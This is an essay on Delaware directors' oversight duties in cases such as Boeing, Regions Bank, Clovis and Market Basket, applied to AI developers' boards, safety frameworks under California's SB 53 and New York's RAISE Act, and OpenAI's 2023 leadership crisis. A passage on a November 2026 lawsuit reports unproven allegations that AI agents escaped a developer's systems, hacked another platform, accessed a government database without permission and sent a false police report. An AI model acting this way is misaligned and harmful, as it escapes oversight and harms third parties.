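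Matera makes a similar point on CLS Blue Sky Blog about companies that use AI to detect wrongdoing. A fall in alerts may be as worrying as a rise, and directors who learn that their monitoring is failing and do nothing may appear to be consciously disregarding their duty. On this view, credible reports of retaliation should make a board more skeptical of managers' assurances.

That is good advice for directors, but it would not have saved the funds' case, because they had not claimed that anyone knew about the missing bolts and kept quiet out of fear. Similarly, if directors of an AI company learn that an executive has threatened its safety researchers, they should wonder what else the researchers are not telling them. But if an accident followed, stockholders would still have to show how the threats were connected to the accident.

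### Production targets

The funds also accused the board of approving production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. They compared Boeing to Massey, a coal company whose chief executive was accused by stockholders in a 2011 case of knowingly violating mine-safety laws and putting miners at risk to save money. Zurn found nothing similar at Boeing. The funds did not claim that the targets themselves were illegal, and she considered the number of airplanes to build each month a business decision.

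The board's papers also indicated that the targets could change. In April 2022 managers expected to be building 38 of the 737 MAX planes a month by the end of the year. By December they had put this off until mid-2023 and had stopped production three times in 2022. Larkin and colleagues credit the board with agreeing to slow production for the sake of quality and safety.

That is a generous reading. The ruling mostly describes managers moving the dates, and the complaint attributed some of the changes to Boeing's inability to keep to its schedule, which isn't necessarily a sign of care. Even so, a company that sometimes delays production because of a defect does not seem to have decided to put profit above the law. A board that postpones the launch of an AI model so researchers can run more tests would have similar evidence of good faith, especially if the minutes record the reason for the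 delay.

### How board papers reach the court

Stockholders often gather the specific facts for a derivative suit by inspecting company papers under section 220. A stockholder writes to the company, gives a proper purpose and identifies the papers they want to see. Investigating possible wrongdoing is a proper purpose if there is a credible basis for suspecting it. If the company refuses, the stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

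Until 2025 the statute did not define which books and records stockholders could inspect, and courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails. Amendments signed in March 2025 largely limit inspection to a list of formal documents. The list includes

- minutes of board and committee meetings,
- materials given to the board or a committee in connection with an action it took,
- annual financial statements for the past three years, and
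- questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers.

Stockholders must now describe their purpose and the documents they want with reasonable particularity, and the documents must relate specifically to that purpose. If a company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce an equivalent. Otherwise, a stockholder who wants documents beyond those listed must show a compelling need and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the additional documents are necessary.

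The amendments make what researchers present to the board more important in a dispute over the release of an AI model. The list includes a memo that the directors received before voting on the release, but generally not messages between researchers. If the board heard a safety briefing and took no action, the list would include the minutes of the meeting but might not include the slides.

The amendments do not apply to requests made by February 17, 2025. The pension funds had obtained Boeing's papers before they sued on February 5, so they benefited from the older rules. They needed those papers even more after June 2025, when, according to *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* in Today's General Counsel, Zurn refused to let them gather further evidence from the parallel federal litigation. Their complaint devoted 95 pages to reports and presentations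 to the board.

When a complaint quotes a document, the court can read the rest of it to check that the quotation is fair, so Boeing's lawyers filed about 150 exhibits. For example, the funds cited an April 2023 presentation in which managers had marked supplier problems and the planned increase in production as risks. Zurn pointed out that in the same presentation, managers described what they were doing about the problems and concluded that the risk was manageable.

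The funds therefore used the papers to prove that the board had received warnings, and the directors used them to prove that somebody had responded. In the first case, the papers had hurt the directors by containing so little about safety. After that ruling, Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) advised boards to document their oversight in papers they could give to stockholders, and the second ruling supports that advice. *Duty of Oversight* adds that good papers may persuade stockholders' lawyers not to sue.

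### Does the law reward a record more than a remedy?

Boeing's directors received reports of safety problems for three years, many of them with managers' plans for improvement. A plane still left the factory without four of its bolts. If receiving such reports and plans is enough to protect directors, a board might concentrate on documenting its oversight well rather than on making the product safe.

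Zurn answered that oversight liability punishes disloyalty, and directors who try to fix a problem and fail are not disloyal. She also worried that ruling for the funds would give directors a reason to ask for fewer detailed safety reports, because the reports could be used to prove bad faith. She quoted the defense's argument that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, who represented Boeing and the directors in the case, likewise argue in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that recurring reports may show that a system is working.

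Yim and colleagues are more doubtful of the ruling, which they think takes a narrower view of red flags than other recent decisions. They note that it gave the board credit for monitoring legal violations that had continued for years. They contrast it with a 2025 ruling on Regions Bank, in which another judge inferred bad faith from a board's delay in ending an unlawful practice. They advise directors to make a good-faith effort to end illegal practices within an appropriate time, and to act especially quickly when lives are at risk.

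The stamping problem best supports this side. In 2023 managers reported that the rate of improper stamping had been steady since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet produced "meaningful improvement". Zurn wrote that directors have no discretion to let a company break the law knowingly. Yet she accepted two years of unsuccessful plans as a good-faith response to continuing violations, and she did not say how much longer the plans could fail before the response no longer counted as good faith.

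Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) describes the ruling as particularly significant because other states have been trying to attract companies by arguing that Delaware is too hard on directors. Nothing in the opinion suggests that this competition influenced the result, and the rules Zurn applied were mostly well established.

When stockholders seek damages from directors, a record of oversight protects the directors more than fixing the problem does. Much of the pressure to fix problems is left to regulators, who usually act against the company rather than its directors. After the accident, the FAA limited Boeing's 737 MAX production to 38 planes a month, and in 2025 Boeing agreed with the Department of Justice to pay another $444.5 million to the families of people killed in the earlier crashes.

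But the record has to contain a real response to the warning. If an AI company's minutes set out the researchers' objection, the executives' answer and a date for checking that answer, the minutes will help the directors even if the executives turn out to be wrong. If the researchers raise the same objection at three meetings and the board accepts the same answer each time without checking it, the minutes will start to support the stockholders' case against the directors.

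## Regions Bank and Clovis: insiders who say the company is breaking the rules

The court did not fault Boeing's directors for managers' slow progress in ending violations. In 2025 the same court took a harsher view of Regions Bank's directors, who had also accepted a slow plan. A former company lawyer had told them that the bank was charging illegal fees and delaying changes to them to protect its revenue.

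Directors have much less freedom when insiders say the company is breaking the law than when they say it is taking too big a risk. Suppose a safety researcher tells an AI developer's board that a new model has a one in fifty chance of enabling a serious cyberattack. A director can believe the researcher and still vote for the release, because deciding whether a risk is worth taking is a business judgment. But if the researcher says the release would be illegal, a director who believes it has to vote no, even if the model would be very profitable.

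Directors can still be honestly wrong about the law. Yim and colleagues note that the 2026 Boeing ruling distinguished imperfect compliance from "purposeful lawbreaking". Delaware treats only the second as disloyal, so whether directors were disloyal depends largely on what they believed when someone told them the company was breaking the rules.

### The overdraft fees

According to *Brewer v. Turner* (McCormick, 2025), from August 2018 to July 2021 Regions charged overdraft fees based on a customer's balance when it posted a purchase, even if it had authorized the purchase days earlier. A customer with $100 might buy $60 of groceries with the bank's approval. If the bank then posted a $50 bill first, the groceries would overdraw the account, and the customer would owe a fee for a purchase they could afford when they made it.

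The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, found that this was illegal and that Regions had known it. In September 2022 Regions agreed to pay $191 million, made up of a $50 million penalty and about $141 million for customers. By then the board had been discussing overdrafts for more than three years:

- **February 2019:** Directors discussed a Federal Reserve bulletin on unfair overdraft practices.
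- **October 2019:** Two board committees resolved to change the order in which the bank posted transactions.
- **November 2019:** The audit committee received a draft legal complaint from Jeffrey Lee, the bank's former deputy general counsel. The bank settled with him privately.
- **December 2019:** Buckley, a law firm that the bank had hired to review the matter, reported to the audit committee. The committee's chair told the board that the changes would take 14 to 18 months.
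- **September 2020:** The Bureau demanded information about the fees.
- **July 2021:** Regions stopped charging them.

Lee said he had urged the bank to stop as early as March 2019 and that it fired him for raising the problem. According to his complaint, the internal group reviewing overdrafts had no power to end the practice, and an executive had hired a consultant to work out how to increase fee revenue even without the illegal fees. Lee said the chief executive then approved a plan to keep collecting the illegal fees until about November 2020, because the bank "did not want to take the revenue hit".

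Katherine Brewer, a stockholder, brought a derivative suit to make the directors personally repay the $191 million to the company (Weinstein, Richter and Ranga, *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices*).

### Why Lee's complaint was a red flag

Brewer listed many warnings, but McCormick, who heads the Court of Chancery, decided that most of them were not red flags. A senator had asked the bank about its overdraft practices in 2017, before the illegal ones began. In 2020 two senators asked fifteen banks to stop charging overdraft fees during the pandemic, but they did not accuse Regions of breaking the law. Other banks had paid large settlements over their own fees, but Brewer hadn't shown that the directors knew about them. The Federal Reserve's bulletin described the illegal practice, and directors had discussed it, but McCormick doubted that it would have been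 enough on its own.

Lee's complaint applied the rules to Regions, which made the bulletin much harder to ignore. It identified the law, the practice and the executives who had allegedly chosen to continue that practice. Spotting legal risks had also been Lee's job. Only the audit committee is known to have received the complaint, but McCormick found it reasonable to infer that the rest of the board had learned what was in it.

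Yim and colleagues consider this a change, since Delaware judges had tended to treat whistleblowers' complaints as accusations rather than evidence. They also note that McCormick treated several warnings together as a red flag, though perhaps none would have been one alone.

The directors had reasons to doubt Lee. He had lost his job, he was accusing the bank of passing him over for promotion because he was a man, and the chief executive saw him as someone who created problems. McCormick said these points "might ultimately prevail", but she could not weigh them against the complaint at such an early stage. An AI developer's directors should be careful about rejecting a researcher's warning because he or she has a grievance. The grievance may help the directors at trial, but it may not get the suit dismissed before then.

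### A plan to stop later

The directors argued that they had responded to the warning. They had hired Buckley and were already changing the system, though more slowly than Brewer wanted. In their view, delay could never amount to bad faith.

McCormick answered that people often delay on purpose. The Bureau had found that Regions could have stopped sooner but kept charging the fees while it looked for revenue that would fully replace them. Lee had said much the same in 2019. If the directors knew the practice was illegal and chose to let it continue so that the bank could replace the revenue first, a court could infer bad faith.

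She contrasted Regions with McDonald's, whose directors had learned of widespread sexual harassment at the company. Managers soon reported new training, a hotline and a revised policy, and the court dismissed the claim against the directors. Correcting a culture takes time, but a bank can presumably stop charging a particular fee fairly quickly if it is willing to lose the money.

Hiring Buckley did not settle the matter either. McCormick called it a good step but reasoned that if it were always enough, stockholders could never win this kind of claim. Regions had blacked out the substance of Buckley's memo before giving it to Brewer, so nobody outside the bank could tell whether the lawyers had said it was safe to wait. If they had, the directors would have a much better defense under section 141(e), but they would probably have to reveal the advice to use that defense.

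The case has not reached a verdict. McCormick decided only that nine of the fourteen directors on the board when Brewer sued faced a substantial likelihood of liability, so Brewer did not have to ask the board to sue. Two directors who retired in April 2019 were dismissed from the suit because they could not have ignored a complaint that arrived seven months later. In December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court refused to hear an early appeal, according to Casemine's *Strict Limits on Interlocutory Appeals from Caremark Demand‑Futility Rulings*.

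An AI developer's board could face a similar choice after a release. Its lawyers might tell it that a model violates a law, while executives propose waiting until the next version to fix the problem so the company doesn't lose customers. Directors who agreed would be accepting much the same kind of plan as the Regions board did. They would be safer restricting the model until the fix is ready.

### Clovis and the unconfirmed scans

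Lee accused Regions outright of breaking the rules. At Clovis Oncology, a small drug company, managers showed the directors slides that contained warnings while telling the public something more favorable.

*In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Slights, 2019) recounts the stockholders' allegations. In 2014, Clovis had no products on the market, and its future depended on a lung cancer drug called Roci. It was racing AstraZeneca's competing drug, Tagrisso, for a market worth an estimated $3 billion a year.

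The trial's main measure of success was the share of patients whose tumors shrank meaningfully. Clovis had chosen to run the trial under a widely used set of rules called RECIST. As the stockholders read those rules, a patient counted as a success only if a later scan confirmed the shrinkage. Clovis was also counting patients who had not yet had that second scan, which made the drug look better.

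| Date | What Clovis told the public | What the directors saw |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2014 | 58% | 58%, with a comment that the rate would improve after second and third scans |
| Fall 2014 | 67% | 63%, partly unconfirmed, beside a confirmed 70% for Tagrisso |
| Winter 2014–15 | Earlier figures, repeated in the annual report | A forecast of less than 60%, and possibly less than 50% |
| April 2015 | 59% | 53.3% for the best group of patients and as little as 37.1% for others |
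| October and November 2015 | 60% | 46%, marked as a mixture of confirmed and unconfirmed |

Securities regulators later said the confirmed rate was even lower, at 40%, when the first figure became public. By July 2015 executives had a final rate of 42%. A week later Clovis raised more than $316 million in a share sale whose prospectus gave a rate of 60%. Every director had signed the prospectus, although the complaint does not appear to say that the outside directors had seen the 42% figure.

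That fall the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for more data and told Clovis that it would count only confirmed responses. On November 16 the company announced a confirmed response rate as low as 28% to 34%. Its shares fell 70%, wiping out more than $1 billion in market value. Clovis gave up on the drug the following May and later settled one investor lawsuit for $142 million.

### What the slides did to the defense of reliance

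The directors had a system for following the trial, which they discussed for hours at their meetings. Slights therefore rejected the claim that they had failed to set one up. He let the stockholders pursue the claim that the directors had ignored what they learned from it.

Slights distinguished business risk from compliance with "positive law", meaning binding statutes and regulations. Directors may risk a company on a drug that might not work, but they must make a good-faith effort to see that the company follows the rules for testing it. Clovis chose RECIST itself and could have proposed other rules, but once RECIST was part of the protocol it had agreed with the FDA, the company could no longer treat it as optional.

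The ruling also addresses section 141(e), under which the directors could have argued that they trusted managers to calculate the rate correctly. Slights wrote in a footnote that the facts alleged would make such reliance unreasonable, so the defense was "inappropriate, at least at this stage". The slides labeled the figures as unconfirmed, and the directors knew that managers were under pressure to match Tagrisso. Many of the directors were also experts, including a Harvard Medical School professor who had led early trials of other cancer drugs. Slights thought the slides should at least have made the directors ask questions.

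The directors lost this protection at the first stage because managers showed them figures that contradicted the ones given to the public. That was enough, even without an adviser's objection. An AI developer's board could be in the same position if executives publicly state that outside testers found no serious problems, while a slide in the board's own papers shows that the testers finished only half their work.

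The directors disputed the stockholders' reading of the rules. They said that RECIST did not clearly require confirmation for interim results, and that the FDA had accepted unconfirmed figures because Roci was on a faster path to approval. Slights acknowledged that they might prove this later, but for now he had to accept the stockholders' reading, which a RECIST guideline supported by stating that certain trials required confirmation. He also doubted that the stockholders could easily prove that the directors had caused the losses, since the drug may not have worked.

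### Teligent: a board that managers told too little

The Clovis directors allegedly knew too much to claim that they had relied on managers, whereas the directors of Teligent, a maker of generic creams and injectable drugs, allegedly knew too little. The FDA sent Teligent several letters about problems found in inspections between 2016 and 2021, and the company went bankrupt in October 2021. McCormick (2026) explains in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* that the board had no committee or reporting system for FDA compliance, and that its audit committee dealt only with securities rules.

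In September 2025 McCormick allowed a claim that the directors had failed to set up a reporting system to proceed. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery allows another Caremark claim to proceed* quotes her description of the allegations as "about as close to an utter failure" as a court sees. She dismissed the claim that the directors had ignored red flags. According to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026), the board had heard about some FDA letters but apparently did not understand how serious they were. The claims against the chief executive and chief scientific officer survived because both officers had allegedly failed to report problems in their own areas.

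The demand requirement did not protect Teligent's directors, because the bankruptcy administrator took over the company's claims and did not need the old board's permission to sue. In August 2026 McCormick let the defendants seek an early judgment only on their argument that some claims were filed too late. The other disputes appear headed for trial.

### When a safety promise becomes a legal duty

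For several years, AI developers could choose whether to publish a safety framework, a document that lists the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model shows them. Since January 2026, a researcher who says that a release violated the company's framework may be accusing the company of breaking the law as well as a promise.

Delaware judges care about this difference. In *Brewer*, McCormick cites an earlier case in which the court dismissed a cybersecurity claim partly because the company had departed only from non-binding industry standards.

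The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, turned the frameworks of the largest developers into something they must follow. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its requirements apply to developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things,

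- how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities,
- what safeguards it applies,
- how it reviews test results and safeguards when deciding on a release,
- how it uses outside testers, and
- how it makes sure that staff follow the framework.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a type the law lists, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Many serious objections fall outside this definition. If researchers warn that a model encourages lonely teenagers to stop seeing their friends, SB 53 probably does not make that a dispute about legality, though another law might.

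The law mainly requires the company to explain its approach and then follow it, and does not set how safe a model must be. Clovis similarly had to follow RECIST after choosing it.

SB 53 also prohibits material false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". This exception covers only statements, so a developer that breaches its framework can still face a penalty even if it honestly thought it was complying. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it.

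This limit probably would not stop a derivative suit in Delaware, because the stockholder would be using the violation as evidence that the directors had been disloyal rather than to seek the penalty.

### Warnings that must reach the directors

Lee's complaint reached Regions's audit committee because he was preparing to sue. SB 53 gives employees another way to reach the board. A large developer must let staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents report concerns anonymously. They can do so if they believe in good faith that the company has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The developer must then tell the person each month what it has done about the report.

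The company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director who is accused of wrongdoing in it. The California Legislature also barred developers from retaliating against these employees for reporting certain concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager.

These rules make it harder for directors to say that nobody told them. Safety researchers would usually be among the employees covered, and if one reported which part of the framework a release would breach, the report could resemble Lee's complaint. Under the quarterly rule, though, a researcher could file a report the week before a launch, and the directors might not see it until the model had been available for two months. The rule sets only a minimum, so a board can ask to see such reports before it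 votes.

### New York and the prospect of a federal law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the act uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's law. Large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (California allows 15 days), or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

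Fines under New York's RAISE Act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state opened registration on November 10, 2026. A week later, the attorney general announced a team to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also passed a law on the most advanced models, which takes effect in 2027.

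Congress could override these laws. In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* says it would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December.

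SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress removed the state rules and put nothing in their place, a breach of a safety framework could go back to being mainly a broken promise. Either draft would impose federal duties instead, though, and directors may not knowingly let the company break those either.

### Accusations from outside the company

In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped from OpenAI's protected systems in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not notice for days. It also alleges that AI agents entered an Australian government health database without permission and sent a false report to the Philadelphia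 police. It claims that the companies' systems are "already autonomously breaking the law". The court has not found that any of these allegations are true.

The groups want a court order against the companies and are not suing any directors. But directors who read the complaint can no longer say that nobody had accused their company of illegality. It is less clear whether such a complaint would count as a red flag. Its general warnings that AI could destroy humanity do not identify which law the company is breaking. Directors can, however, ask their security staff to check an allegation that an agent entered a particular database. If the staff confirm it and say that the model about to be released could do the same, the directors have a warning much closer to Lee's.

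It is also unclear when a developer breaks the law because its model did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Directors may therefore get conflicting advice on both the law and what happened.

### When researchers and lawyers disagree about the framework

Suppose a developer has promised in its framework not to release a model with dangerous biological abilities until outside testers have "confirmed" that its safeguards work. The testers got past the safeguards twice and approved of the rest. Engineers fixed both weaknesses, but nobody tested the fixes. The safety researchers tell the board that releasing the model now would breach the framework. The general counsel says it would not, because the testers have finished their work and the framework does not mention a second round of testing.

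Directors are probably protected if they honestly believe the general counsel. Interpreting a legal commitment is a lawyer's job, and section 141(e) lets directors rely on an officer's opinion. DAVA's directors were not liable for following legal advice that proved seriously flawed. If a court later decided that the release breached the framework, the company could owe California a penalty, but the directors would not have broken the law knowingly. They would still need a reason for rejecting the researchers' objection.

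The directors should first separate the legal question from the technical one. The general counsel may be right about what "confirmed" means without knowing whether the fixes work. If counsel only assumed that they work, the legal opinion doesn't resolve the researchers' claim that they don't. The board needs someone who understands the safeguards to assess that claim, and then needs to know whether their assessment changes the legal advice.

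The framework's wording matters too, because directors can more easily believe the lawyer in good faith when the company's promise is vague. If the framework said the company must repeat the tests after any change to the safeguards, directors would struggle to persuade a judge that they honestly believed no further test was necessary. Clovis's directors had a similar problem with the guideline on confirming scans.

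A director who believes the researchers has to vote against the release or insist on further tests first. The small penalty doesn't change this, because directors may not break the law even when the profit would exceed the fine. For a developer with just over $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is less than a day's revenue, and a launch might easily be worth more. Since the board itself would be approving the release, a stockholder might not need to claim a failure of oversight. They could instead allege that the directors had deliberately pursued illegal profit, as stockholders did in the Massey case. Brewer made this claim too, but McCormick did not need to decide it.

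Some directors will be unsure whom to believe. The rulings do not establish how likely a violation must seem before voting for it becomes bad faith. A director who thinks the researchers might be right, but finds the general counsel more convincing, is relying on advice in the ordinary way, unlike one who thinks the researchers are probably right and hopes that nobody will notice. In this example, testing two fixes might resolve the uncertainty in only a few days. Refusing to wait that long only because of the launch date would look bad.

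The general counsel might instead advise that the release would probably breach the framework, but that the company could finish the tests within a month and was unlikely to be penalized. Directors who went ahead on that advice could not claim they had relied on an opinion that the release was legal. Like the Regions board, they would be accepting a violation now in return for a promise to end it later.

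The board could also change the framework. SB 53 allows this but requires the developer to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. On a plain reading, the directors could drop the promise about outside testers on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new framework weeks later. However, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, and of how far outside testers were involved, no later than the release. If the directors honestly thought the old promise was unnecessary, changing it would turn the dispute back into one about risk, where they have much more freedom. The researchers' objection would be just as serious, but they would no longer be accusing the company of breaking its own framework.

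## OpenAI: who advises the board, and what happened when it removed its chief executive

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors decided they could no longer trust what their chief executive told them, and dismissed him. Within five days he had his job back and most of them had agreed to leave. Delaware law would probably have protected them from liability, but they reversed their decision because nearly all the company's employees threatened to quit. OpenAI has since changed its structure and how safety advice reaches its directors.

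### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI was then a Delaware nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. Its board consisted of three executives (Sam Altman, who was chief executive, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and three outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner). On November 17 Sutskever and the outsiders removed Altman. They announced, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the board to do its job.

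Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Late on November 21, the company announced that Altman would return under a new board, with D'Angelo the only director remaining from the old one.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. According to the summary, the directors acted because their relationship with Altman had broken down and they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, although Altman's conduct did not oblige them to remove him. It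 also found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to answer their concerns. A judge could accept these findings and still uphold the decision, because the business judgment rule protects a hasty choice unless the haste amounts to gross negligence.

### What the directors had heard about safety

In Toner's account, the board's distrust of Altman was hard to separate from its concerns about safety. She said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes were working. In 2025 the journalist Keach Hagey described an example in which Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had approved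 only one. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, responded to Toner's interview by pointing to WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not prompted the dismissal.

Toner and WilmerHale could both be right. Directors may have no particular worry about the company's current products and still conclude that they would not find out if one were dangerous. Under section 141(e), directors who caught an executive in an error like the one Hagey describes could still rely on that executive for other things, but they would struggle to show good faith if they accepted the next claim about a safety approval without asking for the paperwork.

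Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. In an October 2025 deposition for the lawsuit, Sutskever said that much of the directors' information came from a 52-page memo he had written at the outside directors' request. The memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Most of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of it with the other people involved. Altman was not shown the memo because Sutskever thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Looking back, Sutskever thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced.

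Murati and Sutskever were executives describing events inside the company, so section 141(e) would probably have covered directors who honestly believed them. But OpenAI's directors seem to have heard mainly from Altman's critics, much as the Trans Union directors heard only their chief executive's side. OpenAI's directors had a reason for not warning Altman, but they could have checked the memo's main claims with other people before they voted. That would have strengthened their legal position and perhaps helped them justify the decision to the staff.

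### The Market Basket ruling

No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI's directors breached their duties by dismissing Altman, but Laster (2026) decided a similar dispute in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*. The case concerned Market Basket, a New England grocery chain with ninety stores and almost $8 billion in annual revenue. Its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, owned about 28% of the company, and his three sisters owned about 20% each. Demoulas told the directors in 2012 that "there's only one boss in the company," and Laster described him as an excellent operator who saw little need for a board.

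An earlier board had dismissed Demoulas in June 2014, citing his failure to give it information. Employees walked out, customers boycotted the stores and many suppliers refused to fill orders. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and nearly went bankrupt. Demoulas and his sisters then paid $1.6 billion to buy out the cousins who had removed him, and he returned. He denied organizing the walkout, but Laster did not believe him.

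Over several years the sisters replaced his allies on the board until independent outsiders held three of the five seats. The outsiders gave him a list of governance problems, and he resisted change on the main ones. In spring 2025 they heard rumors that his lieutenants were preparing another walkout and boycott. They formed a committee that excluded his remaining ally, and suspended him and key members of his team while a law firm investigated. The investigation did not exonerate him. After mediation failed, the outsiders dismissed him and asked the court to confirm their actions were valid.

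Demoulas argued that the three directors had acted in bad faith to benefit his sisters. After a three-day trial, Laster held that he had not proved it. The directors had rationally concluded that his resistance to oversight threatened the company, and the business judgment rule protected both the suspension and the dismissal. Demoulas did prove that he ran the business well and that the directors had not removed him over its performance, but directors may consider other parts of a chief executive's job.

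Directors therefore have the same legal presumption in their favor whether they stop a release because they believe the safety researchers or approve it because they believe the executives. They also don't need to be certain before they act, since the Market Basket directors acted on rumors. But those directors suspended Demoulas first and dismissed him only after an investigation, whereas at OpenAI the investigation came after Altman had returned.

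The law did not decide who won at OpenAI in 2023 or at Market Basket in 2014. OpenAI's investors were unlikely to win a lawsuit. The for-profit company's operating agreement put the company's mission before profit and advised investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". The directors also owed their duties to the nonprofit, which had no stockholders. The employees had much more power, because they could leave for Microsoft almost immediately. Many also had money at stake, because they would soon be able to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. A board that stops a profitable release on its researchers' advice could face the same pressure, and a win in court would not bring back staff who had left.

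### What OpenAI's directors may consider

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit still controls. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object in return for commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Delaware's conditions, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records a similar agreement with California.

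Under both, the public benefit corporation's directors must consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The California agreement places this rule in the corporation's charter and extends it to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. On safety and security, the rule replaces the balancing of interests that the law otherwise requires of such a company's directors.

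Suppose OpenAI's executives argue that a model is safe and that delaying it would cost stockholders $2 billion. The directors may accept the safety argument but must ignore the loss to stockholders. They can probably consider the good the model would do, such as speeding up medical research, because that is part of the mission. It is less clear whether they can consider the argument that the company needs the sales to pay for research that serves the mission. That argument isn't strictly about stockholders' wealth, but a judge would have reason to be suspicious if the directors relied on it to override a safety warning.

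Minutes showing that the directors discussed lost sales would be harmless at most companies, but at OpenAI they could help a plaintiff prove that the directors knowingly disregarded the charter, which would be bad faith. The charter also makes it safer for directors to stop a release, because investors who sued would be complaining about a loss that the charter requires directors to ignore.

This depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that criticized the restructuring. A dispute about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen would surely count, but it is less clear whether a decision about how many safety researchers to hire would.

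Enforcement is also limited. The nonprofit has no stockholders who could bring a derivative suit. The Delaware Department of Justice explains that the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". If the nonprofit's directors ignored a warning, the most likely plaintiff would therefore be the attorney general, who has many other duties.

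### How safety advice reaches the directors

A researcher's concern normally has to pass through two groups before it reaches a director. Under OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews it first. This group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards for new models. The company's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) then approves or rejects the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

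According to the California Attorney General, the committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets the company's own conditions for release. A contract is also supposed to give it "an effective approval right" over the public benefit corporation's actions on safety. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of that corporation, but he may attend its board meetings and must receive any safety information its directors get.

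Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that it had delayed others by requesting more data before its final review, and that nobody had resisted. This suggests that the committee does not simply accept what executives tell it, although OpenAI has not said which models were delayed or why. Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job properly, because its members are part-time and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. Taylor told the same court that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If so, the committee gets most of its facts from the organization it oversees.

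The two layers below the committee could easily hide a disagreement. The Safety Advisory Group might recommend something that several researchers oppose, and the chief executive might accept it, so that the committee sees a file that shows no dissent. Its members could rely on that file in good faith, like DAVA's directors, who never heard about their law firm's doubts. But they would be safer if they asked whether anyone had objected earlier.

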